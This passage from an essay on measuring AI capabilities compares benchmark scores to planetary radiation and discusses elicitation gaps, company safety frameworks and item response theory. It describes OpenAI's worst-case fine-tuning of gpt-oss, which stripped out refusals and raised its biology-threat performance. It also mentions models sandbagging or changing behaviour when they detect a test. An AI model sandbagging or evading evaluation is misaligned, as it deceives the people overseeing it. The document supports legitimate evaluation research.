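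Developers can also plot scores against the computing power used in training. If a new model falls well below this scaling trend, its score may understate what it can do. This method can reveal a loss specific to one model, but not one that affects the whole series. In AISI's hacking tests, for example, a model could fall exactly on the trend for the smaller token budget even though that budget was limiting its score.

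Classifiers trained on a model's hidden states can reveal stored facts, but they can't rule out a skill that the model can use only by working through several steps.

Voudouris and colleagues propose extrapolating from harmless tasks to dangerous ones, much as engineers estimate a material's tensile strength without pulling it apart. A tester might measure how a model's success at planning harmless laboratory work falls as the work requires more steps and expertise, then use that curve to predict its success at planning a weapon that requires more of both. A model also has no reason to refuse harmless tasks, and less reason to sandbag on them.

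The prediction's accuracy depends on the choice of features. The estimate will be too high if the weapon task is difficult for a reason the harmless tasks do not share, and too low if the task is easier for a model than the number of steps suggests. Voudouris and colleagues call finding the shared features the main scientific challenge.

### Fine-tuning an open model for the worst case

Before OpenAI published the parameters of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to measure a worst case directly. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking.

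They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of several million dollars, but who lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its other abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it expert data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted.

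The biology results show how misleading a test of the released model could have been. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored 0 because it refused to answer. After the training, the model did better than the expert baseline of about 20%, though it still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

The hacking results hardly changed. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, but its gain on harder, professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, it succeeded only when given hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

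Two other methods did little better. Training on a stronger model's successful solutions, or having the model choose among several possible next actions, added no more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts helped more, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional puzzles would take 367 attempts per puzzle. They consider that feasible for someone searching published code for flaws, but think it would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

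OpenAI compared the results with its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area even after this training, and OpenAI released it.

This is much stronger evidence than a test of the released version, because the testers used one of the best training systems available and reported what each method added. They also list reasons they might have fallen short of the maximum. Their training data was small and covered some skills poorly, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They don't estimate how much fixing these shortcomings would add, so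 the upper limit lacks a value for g.

The argument also rests partly on a comparison with o3, another OpenAI model, which the company had already judged to be below the High threshold. The specially trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the rest. But o3 did not go through the same worst-case training, so OpenAI's judgement of it relied on less thorough elicitation. If that judgement was wrong, the fact that gpt-oss is weaker than o3 is less reassuring.

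The study also assumes the attacker has a fixed budget, but the parameters remain public, so someone in 2028 could use cheaper computing power, better scaffolds and training methods that did not exist in 2025. The study gives a reasonable upper limit for a well-funded attacker around the time of release, and a much weaker limit for everyone who will ever have a copy.

### What company frameworks assume

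Several AI companies publish frameworks that link capability thresholds to safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. A framework that lets a company use fewer safeguards when its model is below a threshold depends on an upper limit on what the model can do, so it should state what the company assumes about elicitation.

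OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to measuring "the full extent of model capabilities". If a model might be sandbagging, OpenAI plans either to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or to use a conservative upper bound on what the model would score without sandbagging. The second option requires an estimate of how much sandbagging lowers the score, and the framework's entry on sandbagging gives no method for making one.

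OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, more explicitly treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound "rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. OpenAI therefore adds safety margins, and says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

Under those rules, a failed test is not enough, but the section that introduces the margins does not give their size or the evidence behind them. The section also says that some evaluations can help show that a model has not reached a threshold. That is consistent with treating scores as lower bounds only if the margin covers whatever the elicitation missed, which readers can't check without knowing the margin's size.

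The document is also OpenAI's public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and its framework under a California law on advanced AI. The company's full European framework may contain figures that the summary leaves out, but outsiders cannot test the premise from the public version.

Anthropic's early testing rules required it to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to create a sixfold buffer, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024, the company replaced these numerical requirements with general ones to match the efforts that potential adversaries would make and to estimate informally how further research would improve the model's performance.

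Anthropic explained that specific methods can become outdated, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. This is a fair reason to distrust the number six, but a buffer of unstated size relies on the same immature science. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so someone had to decide what distance was sufficient.

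The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 has no explicit rule on elicitation. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months with its capability evaluations and other evidence, and must put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. When it uses external reviewers, it must choose people with experience of testing for dangerous capabilities. They could ask how much the tests might have missed, but the policy does not require Anthropic to state a figure.

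The policy still relies on upper limits in places. It suggests that an argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage could include assessments showing that they are unable to. Such an assessment needs a premise about how fully testing elicited the models' abilities, and the policy leaves that premise to whoever makes the argument.

Safety cases could make these premises explicit. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as an aspiration and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. A safety case would have to include a line such as "no attacker within this budget could raise the score by more than 15 points", which critics could challenge.

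### Limits good enough for a decision

An upper limit can be useful without being exact. A developer only needs to know which side of a threshold the model is on, and when the model is far below it, an estimate with a generous margin may be enough to show this. Morgan's estimates were accurate even though the limits on emissivity were loose. Better elicitation also takes money and time, so a developer concerned with a particular group of attackers does not have to cover every method anyone might invent. When several very different methods add almost nothing, as in OpenAI's hacking tests of gpt-oss, an ordinary attacker is less likely to find a large improvement.

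The main objection is that Morgan had good reason to expect an emissivity above 0.75, but nobody has a comparable figure for language models. Past elicitation gaps provide some guidance, though they vary greatly with the task and budget. Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it looks if the methods share a limitation, as Krapez's five answers for material A did.

A model with a very low score may still be close to the threshold. On AISI's simulated network The Last Ones, a tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded no complete attacks, even from models that could complete one with a larger budget.

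Such limits are therefore most useful when a developer states which attackers, budget and period they cover, keeps the model on its own servers, and repeats the tests when elicitation improves. They are least reliable for models close to a threshold and for models with public parameters.

OpenAI faced the first of those difficulties in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company's highest threshold for hacking, "Critical", covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. By 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached it.

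Acting before the proof arrived was right in that case, and it did not require knowing Astra's upper limit. The same rule would also hold back some harmless models, and it still needs an assumption about elicitation, because OpenAI has to decide what evidence would be enough to show that a model is below a threshold. The company may yet specify that evidence. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that it had begun revising the Preparedness Framework that August.

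## Why a model's output is not a physical flux

Limits on a planet's temperature are measured in kelvins, but the limits on capability described so far are percentages of tasks solved, because nobody has an accepted way to convert a score into an amount of capability. Premise 2 was that output rises with the hidden quantity by a known law. A language model's output usually does rise with its capability, but no known law relates the two. Planets and models also differ in ways that the three premises leave out, such as what happens to the energy that a planet does not emit.

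### The logistic curve

The Stefan–Boltzmann law holds for every black body. Physicists can derive its fourth power from thermodynamics, so the exponent was not chosen for convenience, and a third power would give wrong predictions.

The nearest equivalent for tests is item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It treats each result as a contest between the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the question. For a model taking a benchmark, a common form is

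score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The symbol σ is the logistic function here, not the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. The function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose α is 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit below that scores 27%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. Going from 27% to 50% therefore takes one unit of capability, and going from 27% to 88% takes three. Researchers know only the scores, so they collect results for many models on many benchmarks and compute the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the scores.

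The one unit and the three units come from the logistic curve, and other curves give different answers. If we call the step from 27% to 50% one unit in each case, the step from 27% to 88% is as follows:

| Assumed relation between capability and score | Units from 27% to 88% |
|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 3.0 |
| S-shaped curve that leaves 0% slowly and nears 100% quickly | 2.4 |
| Mirror image of that curve | 3.7 |
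| Logistic curve, with e^C as the measure of capability instead of C | 11 |

With enough data, researchers might find that one of the first three curves fits best. But they could never use scores to choose between the first curve and the last, because both predict exactly the same scores. Similarly, Krapez's alternative temperatures all reproduced the same radiation data, so those data could not be used to choose among them.

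Physicists could relabel temperature too. If they used T⁴ as their scale, a black body's output would be proportional to it, but other laws that use T would become more complicated. The pressure of a thin gas in a sealed container is proportional to T, and the greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine is 1 − T_cold/T_hot. Gas thermometers and radiation thermometers work in different ways and still agree on the size of a kelvin. Capability appears in no such set of independent laws, so it can be relabelled without complicating them.

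### The missing unit

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has a true interval scale, on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement. Temperature has one, since a rise from 20 °C to 30 °C is as large as a rise from 100 °C to 110 °C. Suppose one person gets six out of ten on a mathematics test and another gets four. The first person's score is 1.5 times as high, and their odds of a right answer are 2.25 times as high. Neither ratio shows how many times better that person is at mathematics.

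One version of item response theory, in which α is the same for every question, does have a well-defined unit. An extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question. This trade between strong assumptions and strong conclusions is a central theme of *AI Measurement Science*, a 2026 textbook by Truong and Koyejo. Lewis accepts that the unit would be real, but points out that it would be a unit of answering questions correctly. Nobody knows how that relates to being good at the subject.

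Time horizons show how much the choice of scale matters. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes at 50% success, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If every minute represented the same amount of capability, this 426-minute gain would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is only 1.3 doublings. METR's formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, so it resembles the equation above, with human working time in place of difficulty.

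The tests can also change along with the models. According to Lewis, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the logistic formula to about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, began to rise faster in mid-2024. At that time, developers were introducing models trained to think before answering, and researchers were releasing many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which suit those models. The newer benchmarks have α values about 1.5 times as high on average, so Lewis suspects that the tests caused part of the acceleration, but calls the evidence far from conclusive. Astronomers don't have this problem, because the Stefan–Boltzmann law doesn't change when they use a new telescope.

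Lewis's argument is a good reason to distrust claims that one model is "twice as capable" as another, or that progress has sped up by some percentage. It is a much weaker objection to lower limits on a model's ability, which require only that abilities can be ranked. Lewis agrees that a higher score on the same test is evidence of greater ability.

The missing law matters when we ask how large a shortfall is. Suppose a faulty grader rejects a fifth of a model's right answers. A true score of 50% becomes 40%, a loss of 0.4 units on the logistic scale (with α = 1). A true score of 88% becomes 70%, a loss of 1.1 units, and a true score of 98% becomes 78%, a loss of 2.6. The same grading error therefore produces a larger loss for better models. By contrast, losing a fifth of a body's radiation lowers its effective temperature by only 5.4%, however hot it is, because temperature varies as the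 fourth root of radiation. Even the sizes of the model's losses depend on the choice of the logistic curve.

### Demand scales

Two earlier projects address parts of Lewis's objection. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) build their scales from the questions instead of the scores. They wrote guidelines for rating 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and the amount of work involved. They then had GPT-4o use the guidelines to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high demand), and called the rated collection ADeLe.

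As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten should be able to answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time on questions that make no higher demand on any other scale.

An ability of this kind does not change when the test gets harder. The 2025 preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues) gives the example of a large Llama 3.1 model that got 62% on questions that mainly required knowledge of natural science. If testers repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times each, its accuracy would drop below 40%, but its estimated ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. The estimate also doesn't depend on other models' results, so new models would not change it. This addresses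 part of Lewis's complaint about the Epoch index.

To test whether the levels are useful, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict, for each of 15 models, whether the model would get a question right based on the question's ratings. They measured how often the program ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing would give 50%. The average was 84% for the kinds of question used in training, 81% for new tasks and 75% for new benchmarks. A Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did about as well on familiar tasks but reached only 79% on new ones, and its accuracy fell much more on new benchmarks.

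These are good results, but they don't show that the steps between levels are equal. The predictor was a random forest, a set of decision trees that sort cases by tests such as whether the reasoning demand is above 3. Such tests depend only on the order of the levels, so the predictions would have been practically the same if Zhou and colleagues had numbered the levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless intend ratios between levels to be meaningful, so that a question at level 6 is twice as demanding as one at level 3. By their rule of thumb, about one person in 100 could answer the level 3 question and one in 100,000 the level 6 question. The harder question is "twice" as demanding only because the scale counts powers of ten. They acknowledge that they have not yet calibrated the levels against real proportions of people.

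It is also unclear whether human success rates are the right yardstick. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers lack sufficient justification for reading benchmark scores as measurements of human-like traits. ADeLe spaces its levels by how rare a skill is among people, though it doesn't assume that people and models have the same structure of abilities. A skill that is rare among people can still be easy for a machine, since few people can multiply eight-digit numbers in their heads but any calculator can do the multiplication.

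### The structured capabilities model

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, instead tries to recover capabilities from a large table of scores. It covers 4,395 open models and 19 groups of puzzles from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. The structured capabilities model assumes that a model's size influences several underlying capabilities, which in turn influence its scores, and that each score also contains some error:

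B′ = L[w log n] + E

B′ contains the scores after a logistic conversion that also allows for guessing, and n is the number of parameters in each model. L is the effect of each capability on each group of puzzles, w is the effect of model size on each capability, and E contains the errors.

Kearns left out one group of puzzles at a time, then predicted the top fifth of scores on that group using the capabilities estimated from the others. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method that makes no allowance for errors in individual benchmarks and 3.561 for a prediction from model size alone.

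The improvement over the existing method was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 64% of the time. About 70% of the improvement came from one group of puzzles, Temporal Sequences. The structured model had the lower error on only 12 of the 19 groups.

The logistic conversion fit the scores better than a straight line did by the usual measures, which is useful evidence that the relation between capability and score is curved. But Kearns assumed the logistic shape and compared it only with a straight line, so the thesis cannot establish how large a unit of capability is.

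Both projects therefore offer ways to predict scores without establishing a unit like the kelvin. People who only want to know whether a model has become dangerous may not need one. The forum post *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* recommends tracking important milestones directly and comparing sample outputs side by side, without an overall number. For example, a developer can check whether a model breaks into a well-defended network without assigning a number to the capability required.

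### Energy balance

A low emissivity also warms a planet, an effect with no equivalent in a test. A planet in a steady state must radiate as much energy as it absorbs. If its effective emissivity falls, it emits less than it absorbs, and the retained energy warms it.

Earth absorbs 238 W/m² and has an effective emissivity of 0.61. Suppose extra greenhouse gases lower this to 0.55 while the absorbed sunlight stays the same. At first the surface is still at 288 K, so the planet sends only 0.55 × 390, or about 215 W/m², into space. The other 23 W/m² heats the oceans, land and air until output again equals 238 W/m². With σ as the Stefan–Boltzmann constant again, the new surface temperature is

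T = (238 / 0.55σ)^(1/4) ≈ 296 K

The surface is about 8 K warmer, but the outgoing radiation is the same as before and the effective temperature is back at 254.5 K. When a smaller share of a planet's surface radiation escapes, the surface eventually warms until the planet's total output returns to its earlier level. Venus is hot largely for this reason. A model does not compensate in this way during a test, so a poor prompt lowers its output without changing its capability.

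The lower limit still holds despite this difference, because it depends only on emissivity never exceeding 1, but the explanation for the gap does not carry over to models. We should expect a planet's surface to be hotter when its atmosphere becomes more opaque. If we learn that a test was badly run, we should expect the model to be better than its score, but we have no reason to think it is better than we would have expected before the test.

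Something like energy balance can arise if developers train to a target. Suppose a developer keeps training a model until it scores 70%, and the grader wrongly rejects a fifth of its right answers. The model has to answer 87.5% of the questions correctly before training stops. A grader that rejected more right answers would lead to a more capable model with the same score. But this happens because the developer keeps training, and testing a finished model does not make it more capable.

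An infrared thermometer pointed at a dull metal block is a closer comparison than a planet. Suppose a thermostat-controlled heater keeps the block at 400 K, the block's emissivity is 0.6 and its surroundings are very cold. If the thermometer assumes an emissivity of 1, it will read 352 K. Covering the block with paint that has an emissivity of 0.95 raises the reading to 395 K, although the block is still at 400 K. Better elicitation is like the paint, because it brings the measurement closer to a quantity that already existed.

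### Independent measurements

The engineer could also press an ordinary thermometer against the block and find that it was at 400 K. Landers made the same kind of check on Venus.

No instrument measures a model's capability in this way. Testers can compare a score with a better score, but that is like comparing the infrared readings before and after painting the block. The 43 K difference shows that the first reading was at least that much too low, but not that the second is still 5 K too low. Similarly, an elicitation gap shows the least by which the first score understated the model's capability, but not how far the better score still falls short.

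Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, lists this reliance on indirect evidence among the main ways measuring AI differs from measuring length or temperature. The difference is partly one of degree. Even a contact thermometer measures something else, such as the expansion of a liquid, and theory is needed to convert that into a temperature. Lewis notes that mercury and alcohol thermometers used to disagree because the two liquids expand unevenly, and that scientists had to improve both theory and instruments many times to resolve this. AI measurement may be at a similar early stage, in which case the lack of an independent check could be temporary.

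More test results alone cannot show whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Truong and Koyejo explain that quite different underlying structures can produce the same answers. Researchers therefore have to build a case from several kinds of evidence, including the content of the questions and how well the results predict performance elsewhere.

Examining a model's internals is the most promising way to check what it can do. If researchers could find the procedure a model uses for multiplication and show that it works for any two numbers, they would have good evidence of the capability without testing it on many examples. This would require a theory connecting hidden states and parameters to abilities, which classifiers trained on graded answers can only partly replace.

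### Radiation and answers

A planet radiates whether or not anyone observes it, and two astronomers with the same instrument will get the same reading. A language model answers only when prompted, so its output depends partly on which question the tester chooses. The output may also depend on who seems to be asking or on whether the model detects that it is being tested.

One loss factor can account for everything between a planet's surface and space, and it applies to every observer in the same position. A model's loss can differ between tasks, as it did for Oak in the auditing game, and between teams of testers.

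Some elicitation methods, such as fine-tuning, also change the model they measure. Physical instruments can have a similar effect. A warm thermometer slightly heats a small cup of cold water, and using a smaller thermometer reduces the error. Less training likewise gives the model less chance to learn something new, but it may also fail to bring out everything the model could already do.

Perrier adds that AI systems may change between measurements. A developer can update an online model without changing its name, so testers who repeat a measurement a month later may get a different result because the model has changed.

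In another respect, models are much easier to study than planets. Lewis points out that they don't get tired and researchers can reset them. Testers can make many copies of a model, give each a different prompt or budget, and train one copy while keeping the original. Astronomers can't thin Venus's atmosphere and measure the planet again. Repeatable experiments let testers measure much of the dependence on the question, though they don't remove it.

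### One temperature, many abilities

Each small patch of a planet's surface has one temperature, which any accurate thermometer can measure, and a map can show how temperature varies across the surface. A model, by contrast, has many abilities, often very uneven, and researchers do not agree on how to count them.

The *ADELE technical blog* describes three studies that looked for the abilities underlying models' benchmark scores. One study found three abilities, another found a single general ability, and the third found two. The blog attributes such disagreements largely to differences in which models the researchers included. Models change so quickly that the abilities that best distinguish them one year may not do so the next.

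The same table of scores can also seem to come from one dominant ability or from two of similar importance, depending on the curve that the researcher chose in advance to relate capabilities to scores. When Kearns used a linear relation, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the groups of puzzles shared. With the logistic conversion, the largest factor accounted for 41% and the second for 37%. Adding model size to the logistic version hardly changed these shares.

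Benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same ability may also call on different ones. Zhou and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on four benchmarks that are supposed to measure reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy OlymMATH questions, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard OlymMATH questions. The ratings help explain the differences. A typical GSM8K question needs little reasoning, while the hard OlymMATH questions need a lot. GPQA needs less reasoning than easy OlymMATH but also requires scientific knowledge, so a model that reasons well but knows little science scores lower on it.

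This is another reason success is more informative than failure. A model that genuinely works out the answer to a GPQA question must have had enough reasoning and knowledge to do so, so the result sets a lower limit on each. If the model fails, it probably lacked enough of at least one, but the score does not show which. A low score on GPQA may therefore be very weak evidence about a model's reasoning.

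A test score can still give a lower limit for a narrow ability, such as multiplying four-digit numbers under stated conditions. It is much less clear that a score can do this for "mathematics", and there may be no single quantity called "intelligence" for the score to understate.

### Similarities and differences

| Feature of thermal radiation | Does it hold for language models? | Condition or reason |
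|---|---|---|
| Output can be lower than the hidden quantity would allow | Yes | Poor prompts, small budgets and grading errors all lower scores |
| Similar outputs can conceal very different losses | Yes | A score alone does not reveal the shortfall |
| More of the hidden quantity means more output | With a condition | The test must stay the same, and the loss must not grow with capability |
| Output sets a lower limit | With a condition | Testers must remove guesses, leaked answers and exploits |
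| A minimum emissivity sets an upper limit | With a condition | Testers need evidence of how much better elicitation could add |
| The hidden quantity has one value | With a condition | The ability must be narrow and the budget stated |
| One law converts output into units of the hidden quantity | No | Researchers choose the curve |
| A planet warms until it emits what it absorbs | No | A poor test does not make a model more capable |
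| A separate instrument can check the result | No | Other evidence comes from behaviour or needs a theory of the internals |
| Output does not depend on the observer's question | No | A model's output is an answer to a prompt |
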